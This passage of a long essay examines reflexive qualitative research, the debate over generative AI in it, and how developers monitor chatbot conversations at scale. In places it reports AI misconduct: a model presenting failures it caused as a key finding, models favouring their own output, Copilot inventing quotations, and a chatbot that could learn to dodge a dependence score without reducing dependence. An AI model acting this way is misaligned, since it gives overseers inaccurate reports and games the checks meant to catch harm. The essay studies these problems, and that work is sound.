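Braun and Clarke also helped write the best-known case against using language models for reflexive work. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey et al., 2025) presents the position of 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries. Tanisha Jowsey was the lead author, and Deborah Lupton and Michelle Fine were the other co-authors. *Qualitative Inquiry* accepted the letter in November 2025 and put it online on 31 December.

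One of the letter's three premises is that models do not make meaning. They predict text statistically, which the signatories do not count as understanding. If analysis consists of making meaning, a model's output is not an analysis, however much it looks like one. Good output is therefore no evidence against the premise, which makes the premise very hard to test.

Another premise is that this research is human work and requires "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". This could be true even if models understood language. A system might predict exactly what Ilongot men would say about headhunting, but it would not have reconsidered what bereaved men had told it after a bereavement of its own.

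The remaining premise is that the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for it. The signatories, quoted in Glessmer's *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)* (2026), grant that this objection is more ethical than methodological, but see it as connected to the other two. It is the only premise that applies equally to every use of a model, including spam filtering.

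The letter's title and abstract limit its rejection of generative AI to reflexive qualitative research. The signatories call generative AI inappropriate in "all phases" of reflexive analysis, which would exclude even a first pass that a person then redoes. Most deployment monitoring falls outside that scope because it isn't conducted as reflexive research. But some of the letter's wording is broader. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025) quotes the claim that qualitative research in general "should remain a distinctly human practice", and several critics have answered the letter as though it covered the whole field.

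Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) do cover the whole field in a separate position paper, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*. They concluded that the balance of risks and benefits does not support using generative AI in qualitative research. They object to poor documentation, commercial secrecy and wrong outputs. Developers could reduce these faults, so the paper's conclusion could change as models change. The claim that models cannot make meaning is much less open to revision in this way.

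### What the replies dispute

De Paoli wants to replace the question of whether a machine can understand with a testable one, as Alan Turing did for thinking. He asks whether an analysis made with a model comes close enough to a human analyst's. In an earlier study led by Jowsey, Microsoft's Copilot failed badly at thematic analysis. It was given interviews with parents who had traits of borderline personality disorder and with practitioners who worked with such parents. None of its eight themes was about the practitioners, and it made up seven of its eight quotations.

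De Paoli blamed the procedure, because the researchers had given Copilot the whole dataset and every phase of the analysis in one prompt. He reran the analysis with GPT-4o, one interview and one step at a time, and got eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners. About 20 of the quotations GPT-4o selected also appeared in the original human study. He matched the themes mostly by their labels, which is a loose test, but he does show that Copilot failed partly because of how it was set up. His result doesn't affect the premise about meaning, which is not about the quality of the output.

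In *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?* (June 2026), Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer try to make the premise irrelevant. They find models useful because a model represents each word according to its surroundings, so it represents "state" differently in "nation state" and "static state", and it can do this across long texts. They don't claim that models understand. They also object to treating generative AI as one thing, since researchers can choose an open model, learn how its developers trained it, configure it and run it on their own computers. They would tend to agree with the letter's signatories about simply asking ChatGPT.

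Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, argues that a model can prompt reflexivity in researchers without being reflexive itself. Goh runs AILYZE, a company that sells AI for qualitative research, so he has a financial interest in the dispute. His best example comes from a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions. Human analysts had dismissed a child's personal anecdote, but the model classified it as evidence for an argument, and the disagreement made the analysts reconsider what they counted as reasoning. Only the analysts did any reconsidering, so the example is compatible with the claim that models do not make meaning, but it is much harder to reconcile with a ban that covers every phase of research.

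Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) respond differently to the premise that the research is human work. In *Beyond Binary Positions*, they compare models to the software that qualitative researchers already use to organise their coding, and consider them legitimate "under close researcher leadership and control". In the later paper that Glessmer summarises, Nguyen-Trung and Friese add that researchers already think with books, diagrams and colleagues, so reflexivity has never meant thinking alone. But they concede that a chatbot asked to code a dataset produces something that looks like coding without necessarily having coded anything. They would use it to find passages and suggest contrasts, and leave the researcher to decide what these mean. Glessmer likes the idea of using a model to find half-remembered quotations but worries that researchers short of time will accept plausible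 summaries uncritically.

Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI* (March 2026), accepts the concerns about meaning, reflexivity, bias and the environment but denies that they justify rejecting every use of generative AI. She wants researchers to debate epistemic authority instead, meaning who decides what counts as a finding. This distinguishes analysis led by a model from analysis led by a person who uses one. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026), the most direct rebuttal to the letter, also opposes a categorical ban. Its title refers to qualitative analysis in general, a broader scope than that of the letter's title.

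The premise about harm has met the least resistance. Goh says it deserves serious attention, and Greenhalgh proposes addressing it through governance. Ibrahim and colleagues point to smaller models that use less energy. Such models answer part of the environmental objection but do little for workers the industry has already harmed.

Jowsey and her co-authors do not appear to have answered these replies in print. The discussion has meanwhile reached management research, where *Organization Science* published Murray's editorial *Qualitative Research in the Age of AI* (2026) in October. Few sociologists seem to reject generative AI outright. In the survey reported in Taylor's *Is it Okay to Use Generative AI in Sociological Research?* (2026), only 5% of respondents found every use unacceptable, but respondents disagreed widely about particular uses. For instance, 40% thought it unacceptable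 to have a model outline an article, while 34% thought it acceptable even without disclosure.

Friese, Greenhalgh and Ibrahim all defend keeping a person in charge of interpretation. Large-scale monitoring mostly doesn't work that way. In the disempowerment study, a person checked only a small sample of Claude's ratings. In Greenhalgh's terms, the model led the reading of individual conversations, so her case for human-led analysis doesn't support that method.

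### Which monitoring needs reflexivity?

Much monitoring doesn't need a person who can examine their own part in the interpretation. Staff who want to know whether a network of accounts is producing spam, or whether an agent uploaded a malicious package, need to establish what happened. Their background matters little, though it may affect what they notice. For instance, a reader who had never played Dungeons & Dragons might not have noticed that Anthropic's classifiers were wrong to flag the game's combat statistics.

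Analysts need to examine their own part more when they claim to know what users meant, or whether a conversation was bad for them. Suppose two analysts read the six o'clock messages. One, who once left a controlling partner, quickly notices how often the user asks what will make the partner stay. The other, who learned English at thirty, notices that the user keeps asking about idioms. Both patterns are in the log, but each analyst might miss what the other saw. To be reflexive, each would ask why their own reading came to mind first, then reread the log with the other's reading in mind. If they only averaged their scores on a scale of harm, they would lose both observations.

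A single model that rates every conversation also has a position, because its training inclines it towards some readings. Ibrahim and colleagues advise researchers to assume such a bias and find out what a model tends to overemphasize or leave out. But a model can have a position without examining it. If it overlooks idioms, it will probably overlook them in all the conversations it reads, and it has no colleague who learned English at thirty and might notice them.

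### When developers' models read their own users

In the disempowerment study, Claude models rated Claude's conversations, and Claude also conducted Anthropic's interviews about AI. In such studies, the company has an interest in the findings, and the interpreting model has much in common with the one under study. If similar training led both models to treat a certain kind of reassurance as helpful, the rater may not flag it when the chatbot gives too much.

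Some evidence suggests that models judge their own work poorly. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. A reflexive analyst, by contrast, has to return to a first reading and take seriously a better one from someone else. Epoch's tasks did not include interpreting chat logs, so we can only infer that the same habits would appear there.

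An earlier round of the same project produced a failure that looks even more like a lack of reflexivity. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, without recognising that it had caused them. A chatbot interviewer whose follow-up questions help produce the answers could make a similar mistake.

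Newer models may not fix this by themselves. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 newer models. They classed 44% of the findings as expired, mostly findings of failures that newer models no longer show. Only three had grown stronger, including the findings that models acting as judges favour their own output and that a model's praise follows the user's preference. An analyst who reveals the answer they hope for should probably trust a model's agreement less.

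For a developer, reflexivity would therefore begin with questions about its own study. In the disempowerment research, someone had to decide how far accepting a chatbot's draft unchanged counts as giving up something of one's own, and a novelist might have drawn that line differently from a busy accountant. The team could ask what rate of severe cases would have embarrassed the company, and whether it checked a surprisingly low number as carefully as a surprisingly high one. It could also test whether Claude's ratings are affected by its relation to the chatbot being rated, by showing it the same conversations with equally flattering replies from another company's chatbot and looking for the reason behind any difference.

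Anthropic's second report on its cybersecurity incidents shows that a developer can re-examine its own part in an interpretation. Its investigators decided that they had trusted the models' own statements too much, and gave a less flattering account than before. Reflexivity is meant to produce this kind of correction, although the investigators needed extra experiments as well as reflection.

Mythos 5 was worse at examining itself, and some of its answers to the investigators contradicted each other. This doesn't prove that no model could do better. People's accounts of themselves are unreliable too, as METR's trial with software developers showed. But a person can remember a misjudgment and interpret the next case differently. A model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones can do this only if someone gives it a record of its mistakes or retrains it.

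### Practical substitutes

No developer can assign a reflexive reader to each of a million conversations, but a monitoring team can adopt some of that reader's practices. The easiest is to publish the prompts and schemas. Ibrahim and colleagues compare writing a prompt to refining interview questions, and advise researchers to keep every version and note its effects. Outsiders can then see, for instance, that Claude had instructions to disregard role-play that the user knew was role-play, and can ask how it was supposed to tell. Publishing a prompt does not reveal the questions that nobody thought to ask. Readers may also distrust disclosures. In Taylor's survey, 82.2% of sociologists supported mandatory statements about AI use in journals, but only 22% trusted such statements.

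A team can also compare readings from different models, or ask one model for rival readings. Wheeler (2026), in *Technological reflexivity in practice*, compared how ChatGPT and two established programs for qualitative analysis, MAXQDA and NVivo, shaped the analysis of survey answers. A developer could run another company's open-weight model on its own machines, without sharing conversations outside the company, and have people read the cases where the two models disagree. For the six o'clock messages, it could ask each model for the strongest case that the user is a novelist, then for the strongest case that they are a manipulator. However, models trained on much the same text may share a blind spot, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. Disagreement is also useful only if someone takes it seriously, and the analysts in Goh's example could have overruled the model about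 the child's anecdote and moved on.

Qualitative researchers often write a short statement of who they are and what they assume. A safety team could do this before it looked at any data, and include the result it expects and the result it would least like to publish. That would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But people can only write down what they already know about themselves. Rosaldo could have written an honest statement in 1968, and it would probably not have mentioned how little he knew about grief, because he had no idea that this mattered. A model will write a fluent statement about its own leanings on request, but the team would still have to test whether it describes how the model interprets what it reads.

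Outside readers can notice things that everyone inside a company takes for granted, which is one reason to welcome METR's independent investigation of the cybersecurity incidents. But they depend on the developer for much of what they see, and they bring their own perspectives. Someone who evaluates dangerous AI for a living may be quicker to see danger in the six o'clock messages than a language teacher. To understand those messages, a team might do better to find one reader who has lived in a second language and another who has left a controlling partner. Safety teams probably seldom recruit for either experience.

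## How can an interpretation be shown to be right or wrong?

Two careful readers of the six o'clock messages may reach opposite conclusions and both cite lines in the log as evidence. Ethnographers have the same problem, and much of their debate about it has centred on Geertz's essay on cockfighting in Bali.

### The argument over the cockfight

*Deep play* (Geertz, 1972) describes cockfights in a Balinese village of about five hundred people, where Geertz arrived in April 1958. The fights were illegal, and men bet heavily on them. Geertz thought they were mainly about status, whereas the Indonesian elite saw poor peasants gambling their money away. In his view, a man staked his standing along with his money, although the result did not really change his standing. He thought the Balinese went to cockfights much as other people go to *Macbeth*, to find out what triumph or ruin feels like.

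Vincent Crapanzano objected in 1986 that Geertz ascribed feelings and intentions to "the Balinese" without showing which Balinese had them. He found in the essay "no understanding of the native from the native's point of view", only a viewpoint that Geertz had constructed (quoted in Gottowik, *Clifford Geertz in der Kritik*, 2004). *Deeper Play* (2015) adds that the essay has very little description of particular events after its first few pages. If Geertz had reported that a certain man felt disgraced when his bird lost, another researcher could have asked whether the man was typical, or joking. Researchers can't ask this when a claim is about "the Balinese", or about the "users" in a cluster summary.

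Shankman (1984), in *The Thick and the Thin*, complained that thick description has no standards for choosing between readings. Public Anthropology's *Current Anthropology 1984*, a collection of student summaries, quotes him as saying that it "lacks predictability, replicability, verifiability, and law-generating capacity". He also thought Geertz had learned little from trance in Bali because he studied it only within Balinese culture. Comparing it with trance elsewhere, Shankman thought, might have linked it to relations between the sexes. Harrison's encyclopedia entry *Thick Description* contrasts Shankman, who wanted anthropology to be more scientific, with Crapanzano, who was sympathetic to interpretation but found Geertz's explanations too neat for real lives. Both thought Geertz had failed to show how he got from what he saw to what it meant.

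In *Thick Description* (1973), Geertz admitted that interpretive work tends to escape systematic assessment, and wrote that for a field claiming to be a science "this just will not do". He also warned against trusting an interpretation because it is coherent, since nothing is as coherent as "a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story". The same warning applies to a language model's fluent summary. Geertz's own test was whether an interpretation takes us "into the heart of" its subject, but that can't settle a dispute, because each side will think its own reading does.

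Tholen's *Bridging the gap between research traditions* offers a stronger reply, based on how Geertz argued rather than on his advice about method. Geertz had exact betting records for 57 cockfights. In the central bet on each match, the owners and their allies staked large sums at even odds. Handlers attached the stronger bird's spurs in a way that disadvantaged it, so the result was very hard to predict. Such a bet is a poor choice for cheap entertainment, because a loss would hurt more than a win would help, but it makes more sense if men are risking their honour. Reading the bets as contests over status also explains why spectators never bet against a bird from their own kin group.

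Tholen concludes that one interpretation is better than another if it accounts for facts that are puzzling under its rival, explains why the rival seemed plausible, and fits further evidence. These tests come from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who meant them for causal theories.

This answers Shankman fairly well, but only for the readings that Geertz compared. Big stakes and evenly matched birds would also make a fight more exciting, and a bettor might want excitement more than honour. The bettors' loyalty to kin suggests that excitement was not the whole explanation. Crapanzano's objection is harder to answer with betting records, because they show how men bet but not what any of them felt.

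### Asking the Balinese

In 1997 Gottowik read the essay paragraph by paragraph with postgraduate students at a university in Bali, over 12 sessions. About 15 people came each time, some Balinese and some from other parts of Indonesia. They were not the villagers Geertz had known, so this was a late and indirect form of member checking, in which researchers take an interpretation back to the people it describes.

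Students from Java, Timor and Sulawesi, who found cockfighting as strange as Geertz had, mostly liked his essay. The Balinese students grew impatient with it, saying that Bali had more important subjects, such as land rights, and that customs differed from village to village. They found that the essay lacked the drama and suspense they enjoyed at a fight. It also didn't answer their own questions. One student quoted in Gottowik's *Teaching Clifford at Unud* said Geertz couldn't explain why a doctor had recommended more cockfights for the sake of a child's health.

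Gottowik did not treat this as a refutation, because he thought a general account of cockfighting could be sound even if no cockfighter recognised his own experience in it. He gave more weight to a narrower objection. Geertz had treated the cock as a symbol of male sexuality, partly because the word for it allows the same crude jokes as in English. The students agreed that the Indonesian word, *sabung*, allows these jokes, but said that men at a cockfight speak Balinese, and the Balinese words for the bird have no sexual meaning. Gottowik concluded that the sexual part of the interpretation no longer had linguistic support and should be dropped, but that the part about status could stay.

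He argued more generally that agreement in member checking is weak evidence for an interpretation, because people may have private reasons to agree, such as not wanting to lose a source of income. When they reject an interpretation and say why, others can examine the reason, though he denies that being Balinese makes a critic right. The contrast is slightly overstated, because people can also hide their reasons for rejecting an interpretation, and someone who agrees may add a detail that others can check. It still makes sense for a researcher to pay more attention to the reasons than to the number of people who approve.

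### Two ideas of validity

Psychologists and other social scientists who measure things judge an interpretation by asking whether a score captures its construct, the concept it is meant to measure. Income, for example, is an imperfect measure of social and economic position, since it misses someone who has inherited a fortune and doesn't work. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this approach to the study of algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), where they argued that many disputes about whether a system is fair are really disputes about what fairness means.

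Wallach and colleagues extended the argument in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They separate four things that evaluators often confuse: the broad concept with its competing meanings, the explicit definition chosen for one study, the instrument that applies the definition, and the scores the instrument produces. Critics can then say whether they object to the definition or to the instrument. Qadri and colleagues, who draw on this work, note that researchers who measure "cultural representation" in AI images often leave that term undefined. Some have treated it as a lack of bias and others as similarity to a place, so their results are hard to compare.

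Interpretive researchers more often use the criteria that Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba set out in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985). An account has credibility if the people it describes would find it believable. It has transferability if it applies in another setting. Lincoln and Guba left that judgement to people who know the other setting, and asked the researcher to describe the original one thickly enough to let them decide. Dependability means that the researcher worked consistently and can account for any changes of method. Confirmability means that the findings come from the material rather than the researcher's wishes.

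Lincoln and Guba considered member checking the most important technique for establishing an interpretation's credibility. They also recommended looking for negative cases, which contradict the interpretation, and revising it until it accounts for them. To make the work dependable and confirmable, a researcher keeps an audit trail of raw records, notes and successive drafts, so that an outsider can trace each conclusion to its evidence.

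Although the two traditions use different terms, both look for evidence that could count against an interpretation, and neither accepts one because it sounds convincing. Lincoln and Guba describe setting aside some of the raw material and later checking the finished interpretation against it. Machine-learning engineers similarly test a model on data they kept out of its training.

Measurement teams and Lincoln and Guba differ on how to handle disagreement and change. A measurement team needs a score of 2 to mean the same thing across users and months. If trained coders keep disagreeing, the team will usually blame the coders or the codebook. Lincoln and Guba thought that people in one setting construct different realities, so a credible account might have to contain several of them. They also expected researchers to revise their categories as they learned more. If a monitoring team revised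 its categories in March, it could no longer tell whether a rise in scores in April came from the users or from the new categories.

The gap is narrower for concepts that people openly dispute. Jacobs and Wallach accept that reasonable people will never agree on a single definition of fairness, and they want researchers to say which version they are measuring. An interpretive researcher could accept that too, as long as nobody claimed the measured version was the only one.

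### What people look for in pictures of their own culture

Qadri and colleagues at Google developed "thick evaluations" from their study of AI-generated images. The 37 participants came from India (15), Pakistan (11) and Sri Lanka (11). Local research partners helped choose people who differed in ways that mattered in each country, including religion.

Participants first wrote prompts from their own experience in a survey, such as one for a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the images, and each participant then commented alone on whether theirs were good representations. The researchers deliberately did not define "good" or "representation". Participants then met in four-hour workshops, which were held in person in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and online in India. There they compared judgements and changed the prompts to try to get better images. The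 researchers analysed the comments and discussions with Braun and Clarke's reflexive thematic analysis and found five criteria.

| Criterion | What a participant noticed |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The model could not draw the Lotus Tower, a Sri Lankan landmark with one definite shape |
| Missingness | Images of Sri Lanka never had beaches, post offices or railway stations |
| Specificity | The saris looked northern Indian, and a Marathi sari is a little different |
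| Coherence | Women at a press club wore jewellery as if for a picnic, though women go there to protest |
| Connotation | All the Pakistani men had beards, which fitted a Western stereotype |

Standard metrics are closest to the first criterion. They typically compare an image with reference photographs, count skin tones with a classifier, or ask crowdworkers for a score. These methods could find a badly drawn tower, but they would probably miss the problem with the jewellery, because nothing in the picture is impossible and a crowdworker elsewhere may not know what happens at the press club.

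A metric can also give high scores to the wrong thing. One participant from Kashmir explained that a woman in a hijab may make a set of images more diverse in a Western country, but that most people in Kashmir are Muslim. She also wanted to see Muslims without hijabs and women who were not Muslim. A diversity score designed elsewhere could rise as the images became more monotonous to her.

Some participants couldn't explain what was wrong with an image and said only that it had "a vibe", which is hard to include in a codebook. They also doubted their ability to judge other cultures. One admitted he had a biased view of Africa and said he would evaluate images of it accordingly.

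The study gives good evidence that an accuracy score can leave out much of what people care about, and that asking them can produce criteria the developers had not considered. But with only 37 people, it can't show how common each concern is, and the researchers don't claim that the results generalise to other places. They also did not show that using the five criteria leads to better images. They leave for future work which criteria need a thick evaluation and which a metric could handle.

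Images also differ from conversations because the participants could see the whole picture, and their own reactions were part of what the researchers wanted to evaluate. If a Pakistani viewer finds an image insulting, it is insulting to at least one of the people it depicts. But a reader who finds the six o'clock messages manipulative is reporting only their own reaction, and the user may have meant something else. In monitoring, the closest equivalent to this study would be to ask users to interpret their own conversations.

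### Testing a measure of unhealthy dependence

Suppose a safety team wants to know how many people have become unhealthily dependent on a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues included dependence among the conditions that might raise the risk of disempowerment, but the word is broad. It might mean using the chatbot all day, being distressed when it is offline, forgetting how to write without it, or seeing friends less.

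Following Wallach and colleagues, the team would first define unhealthy dependence. It might count a user as dependent if relying on the chatbot damages something they value and they find it hard to cut back. This definition excludes people who merely use the chatbot a lot. The instrument could be a model that reads a month of an account's conversations and scores dependence from 0 to 3. The team would check that the model gives the same account the same score twice, then test whether the scores measure dependence as defined.

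| Test of validity | What the team would check | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the scale covers both the damage and the difficulty of cutting back | The score depends only on hours of use |
| Convergent | Whether scores rise with users' answers to a questionnaire about problematic use | High and low scorers answer alike |
| Discriminant | Whether scores distinguish dependence from things that resemble it | A blind man who has the chatbot describe his post every day scores 3 |
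| Predictive | Whether high scorers later have more trouble cutting back | They cut back as easily as anyone else |
| Consequential | What happens when the team acts on the scores | Users hide their loneliness to avoid a warning |

An instrument could do well on these tests and still be wrong about many people. A score that is right for most students and wrong for most carers might agree well with the questionnaire overall, because there are more students. The interpretive tests are better at finding this kind of mistake.

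Suppose one high scorer talks to the chatbot at two every morning and has written that nobody else understands her. An analyst concludes that she has replaced her friends with it. With her consent, the team asks her about this, and she explains that her husband has dementia and wakes at two, when her friends are asleep. Like the students' point about the Balinese word, her answer gives a reason that the team can compare with the rest of the record. She may still be dependent on the chatbot, but the analyst was wrong about why she uses it, and a warning to see her friends more would be useless.

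The team would have learned less from other answers. If she had said only that she could stop whenever she liked, she might have been right, but people who can't stop say that too. If she had agreed with the analyst, she might have done so because she recognised herself in the interpretation or because she worried that she would lose the account if she argued.

The team would also look for negative cases. If it believes that people who talk to the chatbot every night withdraw from their friends, it should look for nightly users who now see their friends more. It might find someone who uses the chatbot to rehearse difficult conversations and then has them. The team would then have to narrow its claim, perhaps to people who discuss a quarrel with the chatbot instead of with the friend concerned. The South Korean user who regretted confiding in Claude instead of a friend would fit the narrower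 claim.

An audit trail would contain the woman's conversations, the analyst's first interpretation, the woman's reply and the reason for the revision. It would also help other researchers judge transferability. A team studying students could see that this case depended on caring for someone at night, and might decide that it has little bearing on students who stay up talking to a chatbot before an exam.

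Her case also shows where the traditions conflict. The chatbot may be keeping her from sleep, which she values, while giving her the only company available at that hour. The team's definition covers the damage but not her lack of other company. An interpretive researcher would want to revise the definition immediately. For a team that has been publishing monthly figures, a sensible compromise is to keep the old definition for the existing series and start a second series with the new one. If the team still has the earlier conversations, it can rescore some of them under the new definition to see how much of any difference between the series comes from the change in definition.

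### When informed readers still disagree

Discussion settles some disagreements by supplying a missing fact. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant described celebrating Nauroz in Skardu with contests in which people break each other's eggs. Another celebrated with music and sport, and a third had never heard of the holiday in Lahore or Karachi. Sharing these experiences resolved their disagreement.

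Two of them also disagreed about pictures of women in traditional dress. One thought the images should represent the culture rather than a small minority. The other replied that one picture in four could surely include a modern woman. More information about what Pakistani women wear would not have settled this, because they disagreed about what the pictures were for. Qadri and colleagues call such disagreements ontological, and say that discussion helped resolve some but did not always end in consensus.

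A monitoring team should therefore find out what its readers disagree about before it tries to make them agree. If one reader of the six o'clock messages has misunderstood an idiom, a colleague can explain it. If two readers understand every line but can't tell whether the user is a novelist or a manipulator, the evidence they need is probably outside the log, and the team should keep both readings on file until it gets it. Readers may also agree on all the facts but disagree about whether it is bad for someone to let a chatbot write their love letters. These readers have different ideas of harm, and further discussion may only make the difference clearer.

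When the purpose is to publish a finding, the team can usually keep more than one reading. Suppose two groups of readers examine the same 200 accounts for unhealthy dependence. One group counts the loss of a skill as damage and lists 31 accounts. The other does not and lists 14, of which 11 are also on the first list. Reporting both figures, and explaining that they depend on whether losing a skill counts, is more informative than reporting the average of 22.5, which neither group estimated. Any account that meets the narrower definition should also meet the broader one, so all 14 should be on the longer list. The difference in definition can't explain why three are missing, and both groups should read those three again.

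Sometimes the team has to act before anyone can settle the meaning. It can then compare the cost of acting wrongly with the cost of failing to act. Let *p* be the probability that the user is a manipulator, *F* the harm done by acting against someone who isn't one, and *M* the harm that the action would prevent if they are. Acting does more good than harm, on average, when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as:

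*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose one reader of the six o'clock messages puts *p* at 0.2 and another puts it at 0.7. The mildest option is for the chatbot to ask how the partner might feel about the messages. If asking would do 1 unit of harm to an innocent user and prevent 9 units if the user is not innocent, the threshold is 0.1, and both readers should support asking. Suspending the account might do 30 units of harm to an innocent user and prevent 10 otherwise, for a threshold of 0.75, so both should oppose it. They need to resolve their disagreement only for options in between, such as refusing to draft any more messages to the partner. If refusing would do 10 units of harm or prevent 10, the threshold is 0.5, and someone has to decide whose reading to follow.

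The numbers are invented, and real ones would be rough guesses. They also involve value judgements, since a reader who has left a controlling partner may set *M* much higher than a colleague would. The team should record who chose the numbers as well as who interpreted the conversation. It should choose reversible actions where possible and let users object.

A user's objection to a restriction works like a late member check, and the team should judge it by the reasons the user gives. If the user sends a manuscript with the whole quarrel in chapter nine, the team can lift the restriction. It can also reread the notes of the reader who thought the user was a novelist, see which signs led to that conclusion, and look for them in the other restricted accounts.

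## What does scaling cost in labour, standard categories and privacy?

Reading a conversation carefully and writing down what the user might have meant takes perhaps 30 minutes. At that rate, a million conversations would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 working years. If readers are paid $30 an hour, that would cost $15 million. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio over 100,000 conversations at $48.81, which would pay a reader for about three conversations.

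These sums buy different things. The table adds an ethnographer who spends a month with every twenty users.

| Method | Cost for a million conversations or users | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Clio, at the 2024 price | Under $500 | Short answers about each conversation, and titles and descriptions for groups of them |
| One careful reader per conversation | About 280 working years | An interpretation of each transcript, with reasons that a colleague can dispute |
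| An ethnographer | More than 4,000 years | What people say and do outside the conversation, and a chance to ask them about it |

A team can sample to cut the reading, but even $15 million spent on readers would not buy any contact with users.

The $48.81 also excludes staff time. In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, so the computing would have cost about $120 at the 2024 price. Yet Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) calls the pilot slow and resource-intensive. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), staff helped the researchers phrase their questions, ran trials on public data, put each design through legal and privacy review, and checked every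 cluster description by hand. Most of this work grows with the number of questions and clusters rather than the number of conversations.

### Why scale tends to make description thin

Some scholars think that scale itself makes descriptions thin, so reducing the labour of reading would not solve the problem. They argue that large systems have to compare cases, which requires sorting them into the same categories. A safety team would have to do this to learn, for instance, whether manipulation is more common this month than last. In their view, a category that fits every case omits the particulars of each, and the meaning often depends on those particulars.

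The political scientist James C. Scott made the best-known version of this argument in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). A state can't govern by asking millions of people what they want and keeping every answer in its original terms, so it makes people "legible" through surnames, land registers and standard measures. One of his examples is the distance to the next village, which someone in Malaysia might give as "three rice-cookings". A walker can use that answer to judge how long the journey will take. Measuring in kilometres lets an official compare every road in the country, but leaves out the hills and mud that affect the walker's journey time.

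Scott also showed that categories can change what they describe. German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries measured forests by the timber they would yield, leaving out the fodder, medicines and thatch that villagers took from them. They then replanted forests in rows of a single species, which matched their tables. The first crop did well, but later ones grew poorly. A developer could repeat this mistake by training a chatbot to lower a score for users' dependence. The chatbot might learn to avoid the phrases that raise the score without making users any less dependent.

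In *On Nonscalability*, the anthropologist Tsing (2012) calls something scalable if it can expand without distorting its framework. Her main example is the colonial sugar plantation, where owners planted cuttings of identical cane and treated enslaved workers as interchangeable, so they could add land without changing the system. Clio is scalable in a similar technical sense, because every conversation goes through the same questions. But if the partner in the six o'clock messages is also using a chatbot to write the replies, that would change the meaning of both people's conversations, and a pipeline that treats each conversation separately cannot record it.

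Tsing also argues that scalable projects depend on nonscalable ones while denying or erasing them, in a passage quoted in Whiki's *Tsing 2012*, a set of reading notes. The plantation's profits depended on leaving slavery and extermination out of the accounts. The $48.81 figure also omits the slow work behind it, such as rewording a question for weeks, though nothing in a monitoring team's budget is comparable to slavery or extermination. In *The Mushroom at the End of the World* (2015), Tsing warned that nonscalable projects can be terrible too.

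### The Human Relations Area Files

Anthropologists tried to make thick accounts comparable long before chatbots. In 1937, George Peter Murdock and others at Yale began the Cross-Cultural Survey, which compiled data on 150 societies, as White recounts in a paper on Murdock's legacy. They wanted anthropology to become a science that could test its theories against worldwide evidence. The survey grew into the Human Relations Area Files, which the University of Alabama's *Cross-Cultural Analysis* describes as covering over 300 cultures under 700 subject headings. Weeks, in *Human Relations Area Files*, dates the present organisation's work to 1949 and says one of its purposes is to test generalisations about human behaviour.

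This was in effect deductive coding on a huge scale. Analysts read ethnographies and marked passages with the numbers of the headings they fell under. A researcher interested in marriage payments could then pull the relevant passages from a hundred societies in an afternoon. This let researchers ask whether two customs tend to occur together, a question no single ethnography can answer.

The problem with such categories was already clear by the 1950s. Ward Goodenough, who had trained under Murdock, counted where married couples lived on Romonum, an island in Truk (now Chuuk) in the Pacific, and John Fischer did the same a few years later. Both used standard categories, such as living with the wife's kin or with the husband's, but their results differed so much that a comparative researcher would have classified the society differently depending on whose figures they used. In "Residence Rules"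 (1956), Goodenough concluded that mistakes alone didn't explain the difference. The islanders were choosing among households in which one spouse had rights through a family line, not between the wife's side and the husband's as the categories implied, and the same house could fit more than one category.

A larger sample of islands would not have fixed this. But the files kept the ethnographies' original text alongside the headings, so anyone who doubted the classification could check it. Later researchers reduced the passages to numerical codes for statistics, and anyone who used only the codes could not make that check. Outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot were in much the same position, since they received descriptions and counts but no conversations.

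### Can language models do without standard categories?

Kommers and colleagues accept Scott's account of how large systems have worked so far. They think these systems had to run on numbers because only people could write and interpret verbal descriptions. A hospital that wants to help patients live well therefore ends up tracking readmission rates. A language model can read a million paragraphs, each written in its own terms, so they conclude that a system no longer has to force every case into the same form.

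They identify five challenges for such a system. It has to preserve context, and they don't think a list of variables such as country and language can capture that. It should also keep several interpretations of an act when people disagree about it. Their example is the dog whistle, a phrase that sounds harmless to most listeners but carries a political message to some. They cite early evidence that models can tell coded uses from innocent ones.

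Another challenge is to combine people's own terms with those of specialists. A gambler talks about hitting it big on a slot machine, while an AI researcher might describe the same situation as a problem of sparse rewards. Kommers and colleagues want to keep both descriptions. They also want to separate what an experience means from how much it means. A user may rate her nightly talks with a chatbot 6 out of 7 for meaningfulness, but the rating doesn't show what the talks mean to her. Finally, meanings change, sometimes because of the system itself. Kommers and colleagues cite evidence that people rate the same events as more or less meaningful depending on the story they appear in, so a chatbot that helps someone write a journal may change the meanings it is supposed to record.

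They propose that a model write a new codebook for each situation, which would avoid imposing one scale on everybody. For a second-language speaker, the model might write labels about idioms and tone. For two cousins who insult each other for fun, it might write a label for ritual insults, so that nobody scores them as hostile.

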